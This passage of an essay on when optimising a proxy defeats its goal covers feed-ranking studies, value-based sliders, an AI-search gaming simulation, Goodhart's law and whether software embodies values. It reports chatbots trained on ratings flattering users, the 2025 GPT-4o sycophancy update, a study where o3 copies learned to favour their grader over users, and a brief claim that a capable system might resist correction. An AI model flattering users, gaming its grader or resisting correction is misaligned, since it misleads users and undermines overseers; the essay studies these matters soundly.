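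Surveys have their own faults. Milli and colleagues used the answers to build a third feed, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of roughly 20. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side, which people were less keen to see. Attacks on the reader's own side were rarer than in Twitter's feed, while attacks on the other side were about as common.

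Many tweets tied because participants could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no". When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without showing readers more tweets from their own side. But readers had not asked for this tie-break, which added the researchers' own judgement about what makes a feed better.

Platforms can use both kinds of evidence. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that adding survey answers to a ranking can make users more likely to stay. Clicks are probably a good guide to whether someone prefers football or gardening, but they are a much worse guide to whether that person wants another argument. A ranking that gives replies a high weight treats both cases alike.

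### Sliders for 19 values

Another approach ranks posts by the values they express instead of the reactions they get, and lets users set the weight of each value. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues built and tested such a system on X in 2025 (*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, 2026). It uses 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, achievement, tradition and pleasure.

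A language model, GPT-4o, first scores each post from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 values. The user gives each value a weight between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more). The system multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results and sorts the posts by the total, as Facebook did with predicted reactions.

Suppose one post praises a nurse who has won an award, and scores 4 for caring and 3 for achievement. Another announces a promotion and scores 0 and 6. If a reader sets caring to 1 and achievement to −0.5, the nurse post gets 2.5 points and the promotion post gets −3. If a reader sets achievement to 1 and leaves caring at 0, they get 3 and 6, so the promotion post comes first.

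The first study tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by their values. Each of 141 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, then saw their own feed in X's order beside a version ranked by a value they had rated highly. They identified the value-ranked version 76.1 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Recognition was about 90 percent for caring but 47 percent for "interpersonal conformity", which the questionnaire's theory defines as avoiding upsetting or harming others.

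In the second study, 250 people set the sliders themselves. They recognised their feed 72.6 percent of the time if they had changed one slider and 61.5 percent of the time if they had changed more than one. Nearly all of the 47 people who could adjust all 19 sliders chose weights that at least loosely matched their questionnaire answers. The resulting order had almost nothing in common with X's.

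These studies show that the sliders have an effect people can see, but each participant tried the feed in a single session, so the studies don't show whether people would be happier with it or keep using it. The system also rearranged only posts that X's ranking had already selected, so a reader who wanted more posts about nature could get only as many as X had supplied.

The researchers chose the list of values, basing it on Schwartz's theory because the theory aims to cover the whole range of basic human values, describes which ones conflict, has been tested in many cultures, and provides a list short enough for a screen of sliders. They say another list that meets these conditions could replace it. They also renamed some values to make them easier to understand. "Dominance" became "power", "universal concern" became "equality", and "interpersonal conformity" became "respect", though users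 might not guess the original terms from the new names.

The scoring scale contains another choice that users can't see. A post gets 0 for tolerance if it either has nothing to do with tolerance or attacks it. So a reader who moves the tolerance slider to the top will get more posts that promote tolerance, but the slider can't push intolerant posts below unrelated ones. The language model's judgements were slightly closer to the average human rating than a typical individual's were. But the researchers warn that such models may lean towards Western values, and all their participants lived in the United States.

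### When authors learn the ranking

Most of these experiments changed the feed for a few hundred or a few thousand people while everyone who posted went on writing for the ordinary ranking, so they couldn't measure the change in posts that the Polish parties described. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that researchers have paid too little attention to this effect. People learn from the ranking which posts spread, and over time this changes the supply of information for everyone, including readers whose beliefs no single post would change.

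Researchers can simulate experiments that would be hard to run on a whole platform's authors. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) did this for AI search, where a language model decides which web pages to draw on for an answer. The study used 20 queries in each of six areas, including retail, news and debate, with five to ten documents per query. One language model ranked the documents. The program then identified the five measurable features, such as length or number of statistics, that best distinguished the top tenth from the rest. In each round, a second model rewrote some of the lower-ranked documents, about 29 percent on average, to resemble the top-ranked ones, under instructions to keep the facts unchanged. The ranking model stayed the same for all 20 rounds.

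A third model, from a different company, judged the documents' accuracy, completeness and usefulness. At the start, documents that resembled the winners tended to be slightly better. After 20 rounds this link had weakened in all six areas, with the correlation falling by between 0.018 and 0.107, so a high rank had become a poorer sign of a good document. The documents' average quality hardly changed in several areas and rose in retail.

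Rewriting towards randomly chosen features did not weaken the link between resemblance and quality in retail or debate. In news it weakened the link by 0.036, about a third of the 0.104 seen when authors copied the winners. So copying the winners seems to have caused most of the effect, though perhaps not all of it in news.

The simulation probably understates the danger of false claims, because real authors are not instructed to keep facts accurate, and a publisher who gains from a false claim may well add one. It probably overstates the danger of publishers gaming the ranker, because the simulated authors got a much clearer picture of what it rewarded than a real publisher would, and real companies change their rankers when they notice abuse. Rank was also never a very good guide to quality, since the correlations were weak from the start (0.11 in retail, for example).

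### Approval as a training signal for chatbots

A chatbot writes its own answers, and its training in effect ranks them. After learning to predict text, most chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They then adjust the chatbot so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

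In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a weak business plan, and 60 out of 100 raters prefer a flattering answer to a candid one. The flattering answer then scores higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

Training can turn this modest preference into a near-certainty. Developers normally add a penalty, with strength β, for drifting too far from the chatbot's earlier behaviour. A fully optimised chatbot then multiplies its original odds of giving the flattering answer by e^(0.41/β). If it was equally likely to give either answer before training and β is 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1. Users would get the candid answer less than 2 percent of the time, although 40 percent of raters preferred it.

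OpenAI had a public failure of this general kind when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers. Adding a new reaction to a feed's formula has a similar effect, because each added term reduces the others' share of the total. The company called its explanation an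 early assessment and did not publish the reward signals' weights, so outsiders can't tell how much the buttons contributed.

OpenAI's checks before the release were also poorly suited to finding the problem. The new version did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But a trial that measures whether people like a chatbot will make flattery look like an improvement. Checking the health-risk score against actual spending would have failed in the same way. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went with the users' ratings. It later said that had been the wrong decision.

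GPT-4o flattered users partly because their ratings helped to train it. When someone or something else does the grading, a model may learn to please the grader at the users' expense. Højmark and colleagues (2026) tested this with OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and taught each copy that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Copies from later in the run more often did what the grader wanted.

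Because the researchers compared stages of the same run, the increase is good evidence that the training caused the shift. The conflict was artificial, though, and companies normally add safety training before they release a model, so we can't infer from the result how often a released chatbot would side with its grader. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, van der Weij and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical account of why such habits might spread. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computing power, training on a wider variety of tasks favours strategies that work on all of them, such as finding out what the grader rewards, over skills that help with only one task.

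## When maximising a proxy makes the real goal worse

Training a chatbot hard on people's ratings can make it flatter users almost every time. But optimising hard for a proxy also works well in some cases. A school that admits only applicants with high test marks usually gets stronger students than one that draws lots. Several researchers have tried to work out mathematically when optimising hard for a proxy causes it to fail.

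### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a proxy can come apart from its goal.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors | A basketball team drafts players on height alone and misses better, shorter ones |
| Extremal | The usual relationship breaks down at extreme values | An instrument under-reads winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings stop tracking the damage |
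| Causal | Acting on the system changes the relationship | A company puts many windmills in a windy area, and they slow the wind |
| Adversarial | Other people exploit the proxy for their own ends | Officials pay for dead cobras, so people breed cobras |

The cobra story is set in colonial India and may not be true. The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), which also explains why extremal failures are harder to foresee than regressional ones. Someone who knows roughly how large the proxy's errors are can correct for lucky ones, but data from ordinary conditions may not show what happens in extreme ones.

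Regressional and extremal effects can occur when someone only picks from existing options. A causal effect requires someone to change the system. An adversarial effect requires another person with different aims, such as the MIT users who restarted long jobs to get ahead. Several of these effects often occur together.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe the collapse of the statistical relationship between proxy and goal, which can happen without harming the goal. A team that drafts by height will probably still beat one that drafts at random. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to Garrabrant's earlier version of the list, objects that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The regressional variant is very common, since every imperfect measure has errors. How much those errors matter depends on their size and on whether they are related to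 the goal.

### Selecting on a score with ordinary errors

Suppose an employer tests many applicants. Each applicant has a true ability G, and the test result M equals G plus an error. Ability and error both average 0 across applicants. The employer hires everyone whose result is above a threshold m, and selects more strictly by raising m.

Majka and El-Mhamdi worked out what happens if ability and error both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. Let a be the variance of ability (a measure of how much it varies), b the variance of the error, and c their covariance, which is positive if able applicants tend to have lucky errors and negative if they tend to have unlucky ones. For high thresholds, the average ability of those hired is approximately

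(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m.

| a | b | c | Multiplier | Average ability if the threshold is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | About 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | About 7 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 1.00 | About 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.20 | About 2 |
| 1 | 4 | −1.5 | −0.25 | About −2.5 |

In the top row, the people hired are less able than their test results suggest, but doubling the threshold to 20 still doubles their average ability, to about 16. Even in the fourth row, where the test is mostly noise, a higher threshold selects more able people. A negative covariance between ability and error can help, as in the third row. Errors there usually lower able applicants' scores, so they must be very able to pass.

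Selection does harm only in the bottom row. There, errors lower the able applicants' results so much that they tend to score below the others, so the test was misleading before anyone raised the threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude such cases by assuming that a is greater than b, which guarantees that a + c is positive. With normal distributions, a proxy that is positively related to its goal at the start never becomes harmful, however strict the selection.

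The correlation between result and ability still falls towards zero among those hired. In the top row, it is 0.89 for all applicants but only about 0.2 for those with results above 20. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome "benign" because the goal keeps improving. An employer who looked only at the people hired would find the test barely predicted ability, and might drop it even though it was working well.

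### When a few errors are enormous

Other kinds of error can make it useless to select only the highest scorers. In an invented example, a website has 10,000 articles whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10. A counter measures quality perfectly, except that a fault adds 20 points to the scores of ten random articles. Across the whole site, the correlation between score and quality is still about 0.98, but the ten highest scores all belong to the articles affected by the fault, so choosing the top ten is no better than choosing ten at random.

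| Articles chosen by highest reading (invented) | Average quality |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 5.0 |
| Top 1,000 | 9.5 |
| Top 100 | 9.5 |
| Top 20 | 7.5 |
| Top 10 | 5.0 |

The top ten are the ten articles with the fault, and on average they are no better than ten chosen at random. An editor could rely on the counter to find a hundred good articles, but not to find the single best one.

Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. Wealth is heavy-tailed, while adult height is light-tailed. If two light-tailed quantities add up to an unusually high total, both are usually fairly high. If both are heavy-tailed, usually one is enormous and the other is ordinary. So if the errors are heavy-tailed and the goal is not, the very highest proxy scores usually include enormous errors.

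El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, calculated how selecting by a proxy affects a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the proxy's errors follow an exponential distribution, the average goal rises as selection gets stricter and then levels off. If the errors follow a power law, which has a heavier tail, the average goal rises and then falls back to where it started. In their illustration, the errors varied only 1/256 as much as the goal.

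They also give a rough rule for how selective one can be when errors are heavy-tailed. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal, choosing a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. That share is about half at a correlation of 0.9 and about 14 percent at 0.99. Choosing the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, which few real measures approach. The rule is much too strict for normally distributed errors.

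If a proxy's errors are independent of the goal, selecting by the proxy can't produce a worse average result on the goal than choosing at random. A better candidate needs a smaller error in its favour to pass any given threshold, so the candidates that pass are at least as good on average as the rest. Hard selection can still lose earlier gains, but it can do worse than chance only if the errors are related to the goal. On the invented website, this would happen if the fault mainly affected bad articles.

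Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case in which the candidates that do worst on the real goal are the most likely to have huge errors in their proxy scores. In one version, the average true value is 1 before selection and about 1.8 among candidates with proxy scores above 4, but it falls to about 0.14 among those above 10 and 0.003 among those above 20. Someone who tested only moderate thresholds would have concluded that the proxy worked.

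Researchers know little about which real proxies have heavy-tailed errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. It proves that if the scoring errors are heavy-tailed, the usual penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour may not help. A chatbot can get an extremely high average score by very occasionally giving an answer that the reward model hugely overrates, even though it hardly drifts and its answers are no more useful than before.

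They tested two reward models on thousands of texts and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were light-tailed too. This is mildly reassuring, but their guarantee for light-tailed errors also requires the errors to be independent of how useful an answer is, which they think is probably false in practice. Flattery is a plausible example, since raters may overrate an answer because it hides a problem the user needed to know about.

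A proxy can also be badly wrong when the system changes its users. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose users gradually come to like what they have already seen. The designers measured satisfaction with a model that was right about users' original tastes but underestimated how quickly those tastes would shift. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, predicted and actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest predicted satisfaction, 61,099, had an actual satisfaction of 986, while the highest actual satisfaction of any version was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say this simple simulation is not compelling evidence about real recommenders, but it does show that a proxy can correlate well with the real goal across all the options and still be badly wrong about the option that scores highest on it.

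### A proxy that leaves something out

The employer using the test only chooses among applicants, whose abilities are fixed. Many systems instead change the world to raise a proxy, which uses up resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) by describing the world as a list of features, such as revenue or well-being. More of any feature is better, other things being equal, but resources are limited. The proxy includes only some of the features.

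One of their examples is a recommender whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four features' values can't add up to more than 100. If no feature can fall below zero, the best the designers can do is 5 of each, a total of 20. If their proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, maximising it gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, a total of about 14.1.

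Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that whenever a system keeps raising such a proxy until it settles at a maximum, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little, use the freed resources to increase a feature in the proxy, and get a higher score, so it would not yet have reached the maximum.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), uses a smaller example. There are two features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. The true value is x + y, but beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. The possible states are those in which neither feature is negative and

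2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of a feature takes twice as many resources as the one before, so a balanced state is best. The true value peaks at about 6.64, when x = y ≈ 3.32. The table shows one possible route from (3, 3) to the highest possible x.

| Stage | x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources all spent on x | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Some of y given up | 4 | 2 | 6 |
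| Most of y given up | 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| All of y given up | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the proxy and the true value rise together because there are spare resources. Once those run out, each further gain in x reduces y by more, and the last quarter of a unit of x lowers it by two units.

Starting from (2, 2) leads to the same end point, but the true value there, 4.25, is higher than the initial 4. Maximising the proxy is therefore better than doing nothing, but it is still a poor plan, since stopping at (4, 2) would have given 6.

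### When is the result worse than the starting point?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked when maximising an incomplete proxy is certain to end badly. Their answer uses a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It concerns the set of all states that stay within the resource limit and have at least a chosen level of true value, ignoring any minimum on the features. Compactness requires this set to be closed and bounded, however low the chosen level is. Roughly, this means that nobody can keep moving in one direction forever without either running out of resources or falling below that level.

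They proved that Compactness holds exactly when maximising any incomplete proxy can do unlimited damage, provided an omitted feature can fall far enough. Neth's example satisfies Compactness. If y could fall to −10 instead of stopping at 0, x would end at about 4.32 and the true value at about −5.68. A lower minimum for y would reduce the true value further.

One of Neth's two objections is that the theorem depends on how far the omitted features can fall, which in reality may not be very far. In his example, y cannot fall below 0, and someone who starts at (2, 2) ends up better off even though Compactness holds. So Compactness is too weak to show that maximising a proxy will do harm.

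Neth also objects that Compactness is too strong, because it excludes any measure of value that has a lowest level. If that level is 0, for example, the set of affordable states at least that good includes every affordable state, even those with arbitrarily low amounts of some feature, so it is unbounded. Yet giving value a lowest level doesn't make a proxy safe. Neth rescales x + y to lie between 0 and 1 while keeping all the states in the same order. Compactness then fails, but going from (3, 3) to (4.25, 0) still makes things worse.

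He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best possible state has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to the best outcome, because it drives all the omitted features to their minimum. Actual Balance, which is stricter, holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum now and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. In that case, maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than they were.

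Actual Balance gives the right answer for both starting points. When y is 0, the true value is at most 4.25. This is worse than the 6 at (3, 3), so the condition holds there, but better than the 4 at (2, 2), where it fails. Neth's conditions also require less precision about value. Actual Balance requires only an ordering of states from better to worse, and Minimal Balance requires only knowing which states are best.

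Actual Balance is the condition that losing all of some omitted feature would be worse than the current situation. The earlier theorem has already established that the feature will be lost, so one could object that the condition assumes most of what it is meant to prove. This also makes the condition useful in practice, because it turns an abstract worry into a question people can discuss. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Most academics would say that no number of papers could make up for their having no significance at all.

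It is unclear whether any real system meets the theorem's conditions. The system must be able to trade away each omitted feature for more of the proxy, and it must continue until no such trade remains. A feed can replace calm posts with angry ones, but it can't remove all calm from its users' lives. Neth acknowledges that his results concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins.

### Including everything with the wrong weights

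*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proxy that includes every feature that matters may still fail if it weighs them wrongly. Its example is a program that runs a restaurant, with a proxy that counts both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the proxy weighs these badly enough, the program may buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

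They proved that a proxy of this kind can lead to any state in which nobody can increase one feature without reducing another, including the worst such state. They note that this shows only that such proxies exist, not that designers are likely to choose one.

In Neth's example, fairly large mistakes in the weights do little damage. A proxy that counts x twice as much as y leads to a true value of about 6.47, close to the best possible 6.64. If it counts x ten times as much, the true value is about 5.05, worse than the starting value of 6 but better than the 4.25 that comes from ignoring y. So a crude measure of a neglected feature can be much better than none, at least where each extra unit of a feature takes steadily more resources.

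### If people disagree about the goal

All these models assume there is one true goal, even if nobody can measure it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the problem of combining several people's preferences to future work, and Neth also sets it aside. But in many systems that rank people, the main difficulty is disagreement about the goal.

Suppose the results of Neth's proxy affect both Amina and Dan. Amina values x and y equally, but Dan values x three times as much as y.

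| State (invented valuations) | x | y | Value to Amina (x + y) | Value to Dan (3x + y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Where Amina would stop | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 | 13.75 |
| Where Dan would stop | 3.91 | 2.32 | 6.23 | 14.04 |
| Highest possible x | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 12.74 |

Maximising x is a proxy failure by Amina's standard but an improvement by Dan's. They can agree on every measurement of x and y and still disagree about whether the proxy has failed. Better data would not settle the disagreement, because there is no error to measure until someone decides whose valuation counts.

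In the UK liver scheme, someone who wants to prevent deaths on the waiting list would judge the five-year score by a different standard from someone who wants to add as many years of life as possible. A designer who calls one of these aims the true goal and the other a side effect has already made a value judgement.

The models also treat value as a single total, so a proxy can raise the total while failing a particular group. They also leave out people's reactions to the proxy. The employer's applicants don't study for the test or cheat, and nobody in Neth's example lies about x. If cheating is easiest for people who couldn't pass honestly, the weakest candidates' scores will have the largest errors, which is the kind of case where hard selection does worse than chance.

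### Stopping before the maximum

Maximising a proxy often helps at first, so an obvious remedy is to stop early. Neth suggests maximising the best available proxy while things seem to be improving, stopping when they get worse, then looking for a better proxy. This only requires people to notice whether they are doing better or worse on the true goal, not to measure it exactly.

Even that can be difficult, because harm may appear years later or have an unrelated cause, and an organisation may have legal or institutional reasons to keep going. People with different goals will also disagree about when to stop. Between x = 3.58 and x = 3.91, Amina sees the situation getting worse while Dan sees it getting better.

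Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can tell in advance when maximising a proxy will start to make the real goal worse. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need to limit optimisation, since a capable system might resist correction once the harm was visible. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) offers a more hopeful result called Goldilocks' law. In its model, a sufficiently capable system that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy is astronomically detailed. But under certain conditions, some simpler proxy leads to better results than today's if the system's capabilities are limited enough. The law guarantees that such a proxy and limit exist, but not that anyone will find them.

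A limit doesn't always have to be exact. On the invented website, choosing the top 100 articles works as well as choosing the top 1,000. An editor who needs only ten could draw them at random from the top 1,000 and get an average quality of about 9.5 instead of 5. Cross and colleagues recommend such designs, called quantilizers, which pick at random from the best-scoring share of options. If the counter had no fault, the random draw would lower the average quality by about half a point, a small loss in return for protection against an unknown error. A random draw would be harder to justify where the candidates are patients with a strong claim to be first.

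Another way to limit the damage is to hold the omitted features steady. In Neth's example, someone who starts at (3, 3) and refuses to let y fall would end with a true value of 6.58, almost the best possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works in general if the proxy weighs the remaining features correctly, but they admit that a system can't easily protect a long list of features that nobody has written down. The method is most useful when designers know which features they are leaving out and can at least detect a fall in them.

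### Using several proxies

Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining proxies might make each one's errors matter less, but the result depends on how they are combined. Suppose the website installs a second counter, which wrongly adds 20 points to a different ten articles. Averaging the two readings makes the ranking worse. A single fault still adds 10 points, enough to lift an article above every correctly measured one, so about 20 wrongly scored articles are now at the top instead of ten. Taking the lower of the two readings removes the problem unless both counters fail on the same article, which would be very unlikely.

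Adding more proxies doesn't help if they all leave out the same thing. Several health-risk scores that all predicted cost would have this problem. Neth makes the same point about sets of proxies in general.

Designers can also change the proxy over time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell calculate each feature's "sensitivity", which is roughly how much true value a small amount of extra resources would add if spent on that feature. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, resources spent on y produce four times as much value as resources spent on x, so the designer should switch the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a system reaches the best possible state if its proxy always includes the most and least sensitive features and the system holds everything else constant. Neth objects that designers would have to know the true goal to calculate sensitivities, and if they knew it, they wouldn't need a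 proxy.

His own framework suggests a more modest use of the idea. He defines the "ideal proxy loss" as the gap between the best possible result and the result of maximising the proxy. In his example, this gap is about 2.4. Finding and pursuing the true goal is worthwhile if it would cost less than this loss. An organisation that finds a feature too expensive to measure should therefore compare the expense with what it would lose by ignoring the feature, although it can only estimate that loss.

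### What an audit has to check

An audit that measures how well a proxy tracks its goal across all cases can miss the failures described here. On the invented website, an auditor who checked 100 random articles would have about a 10 percent chance of finding one with the fault. Checking the articles with the ten highest readings would reveal it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that designers need to validate a proxy under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide. It also warns against assuming that every proxy becomes harmful, or that stronger optimisation always makes matters worse.

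El-Mhamdi and Hoang add that testing on a fixed set of past data is not enough for a system that changes its surroundings. In their simulation, a recommender did well with users whose tastes changed slowly but failed with users whose tastes changed fast. To detect such a failure, an auditor would have to keep measuring after release, preferably with a comparison group that doesn't use the system. The comparison would also help with Neth's worry about causes, because an unrelated event would affect both groups.

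As with the health-risk score, an auditor needs evidence that doesn't come from the proxy. This evidence can be expensive, such as a doctor's full examination or a long interview, because the auditor needs it for only a small sample. The result also depends on who chooses what to examine. In Neth's example, an auditor hired by Dan would report that the proxy had succeeded, while one hired by Amina would report that it had failed. An audit report should therefore state which goal the auditor used and who chose it.

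## Whether software can embody values

An auditor can report that a program served one person's goal and failed another's without saying that the program has goals of its own. Many philosophers of technology go further and say that a machine or program can embody values. Others think that only people have values. Which view is right affects whether someone who calls a program unfair needs to show only what it does or also what its designers wanted.

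### The case for neutrality

*Values in Technology and Disclosive Computer Ethics* (Brey, 2009) sets out the usual argument that technology is neutral, then rejects it. People use hammers to drive in nails, but they can also use them to flatten dough, hold down papers or kill someone. No effect occurs in all these uses, so it seems ethics should be concerned with the people who use hammers, not the hammers.

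Philosophers seldom explicitly defend the view that technology is value-neutral. Heyndels names Joseph Pitt's 2014 paper "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" as the clear exception. Miller reconstructs Pitt's argument in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* If artefacts, or things people make for a purpose, contained values in any interesting sense, we could identify those values by examining the artefacts. We can't, so artefacts contain values only in a trivial sense or not at all. For Pitt, a value is somebody's endorsement of a state of affairs, which motivates that person to act, and an artefact such as a bridge can't endorse anything.

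Pitt considers the blueprint of a bridge over a road. It gives the clearance under the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, and both are just numbers. He sees no principled way to say that the clearance is a human value and the depth isn't. People also see different values in the same object. A university president may see a football stadium as a symbol of prestige, while the players see it as a step towards a professional career. Pitt asks whose values the stadium contains, if it contains any.

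Evidence of harm does little to refute Pitt's view. He can accept that a low bridge stops tall vehicles, and that the people who chose its height may have had terrible reasons, while still attributing those reasons to the people rather than the bridge.

Miller replies that a value can be present even if an observer can't detect it. A blind person who cares about excellence in archery may be unable to recognise an excellent archer, but the archer is still excellent. As for the stadium, a five-dollar bill is worth five dollars only because people share a belief about it, yet its worth isn't just one person's opinion.

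Miller also proposes a test, under which an artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, if it needs certain features to perform that function well, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. The test is easier to apply to software than to a bridge, because an investigator with access to the code can read the rule. In the example of the airline that added 30 minutes to every rival's flight, it is hard to explain the penalty without the wish to favour one airline. Pitt could say that 30 is only a number, like the depth of the roadbed, but the depth has an engineering explanation.

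The test works less well if a feature has several plausible purposes. Miller mentions city benches with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. A council could say that the bars help elderly people stand up, and someone would then have to judge whether that was a reasonable justification or an excuse.

### Moses's bridges

The best-known argument against neutrality is Langdon Winner's 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" *Artefacts & politics* quotes his view that machines and structures could "embody specific forms of power and authority". His most famous example was Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's road and park building from the 1920s. According to Winner, Moses deliberately built about 200 bridges over the Long Island parkways too low for buses. Poor and black New Yorkers, who depended on public transport, therefore couldn't easily get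 to Jones Beach, the public park Moses had created.

The story is doubtful. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced it to Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, which relied on two conversations. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer whom Moses had supposedly told to build the bridges too low for buses. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who inferred Moses's intention after measuring a bridge and finding it only eleven feet high at the kerb. Shapiro, unlike Koppelman, was in a position to know the intention first-hand, but Joerges found no earlier source for it.

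American parkways excluded buses and trucks anyway, with one apparent exception near Washington. Engineers told Joerges that this ban and the cost of raising the bridges were enough to explain their height. Black New Yorkers could reach Long Island's beaches by other routes, including ordinary roads, though few went to Jones Beach. Joerges still calls Moses an "undemocratic scoundrel", and Moses did veto a railway branch to Jones Beach.

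In a reply to critics, *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), Joerges said that his own version of the history could be told differently too, and that Moses's intentions were not his main concern. He doubted Winner's general claim about artefacts, and preferred to look for the power of things in what people say on their behalf. The ban would have kept buses off the parkways whatever the height of the bridges.

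The bridges might still have made the exclusion last longer. A later official could have repealed the ban quickly, but would have had to rebuild the bridges before buses could use the road. Miller thinks it matters whether artefacts embody values because their effects outlast their designers. The argument is weaker for software that one company controls, since Facebook, for example, could reduce the weight of an "angry" reaction to zero without rebuilding anything. The argument is stronger for a shared format, such as the 39 characters for a name in a passport, because many countries' systems have to be able to read it.

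Winner's example still shapes the debate. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) reexamine the bridges using Hannah Arendt's political philosophy, then apply the same approach to social media algorithms.

### Two definitions of an embodied value

Brey replies to the hammer argument that a technology can embody a value even if the relevant effect doesn't occur in every use. People drive cars to work, race them and use them as taxis. They also put them in museums and build barricades out of them. Driving is a central use because it is common and accepted, and is why people keep making cars. Museum display and barricades are peripheral uses because they depend on cars made for driving. In nearly all central uses, a petrol car burns fuel and pollutes the air.

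Brey calls an effect that recurs in all of an artefact's central uses a built-in consequence. If an artefact tends to promote or harm a value in all these uses, it has an embedded value or disvalue. Spyware, for example, has an embedded disvalue because it tends to harm privacy. The tendency can have exceptions, because someone may use the artefact in a very unusual setting or take special steps to prevent the effect.

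A design's effects depend heavily on its setting. Brey imagines a bridge with a clearance of 180 centimetres, which stops anything taller. If it crosses the main road to an island, and most white residents own low cars while black residents mostly travel by bus, it gives white residents easy access and keeps black residents out. This is Winner's example without the disputed history. Brey's definition would apply to the actual parkways only if the height of the bridges, rather than the ban on buses, regularly affected who reached the beach.

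In *Can technology embody values?*, Kroes and van de Poel (2014) add a condition about design. By their definition, an artefact embodies a value if its designers made it for that value and if using it properly tends to achieve the value because of the design. Their main example is a sea dike, whose function, protection from flooding, is hardly different from safety, the value its engineers had in mind. A knife's function, cutting, can be separated from whatever good the cutting does. A dike that leaks badly would not embody safety, even if its engineers cared deeply about safety.

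The two definitions agree on many cases but differ on unintended bias, such as the bias against short voters in the voting machine whose text was above their eye level.

| Case | Embodied by Brey's definition? | Embodied by Kroes and van de Poel's? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, in a sound sea dike | Yes | Yes |
| Killing, in a bread knife | No, a peripheral use | No, not designed for it |
| Exclusion, in the bridges as Winner described them | Yes | Yes |
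| Unequal access, in the voting machine | Yes | No, not designed for it |

Voting is the machine's central use, and short people have more trouble voting on it in election after election. That is enough for an embedded disvalue under Brey's definition, but not under Kroes and van de Poel's, because nobody designed the machine to exclude short people. The definitions differ in the same way on the health-risk score, which understated Black patients' needs although its developer had left race out of it.

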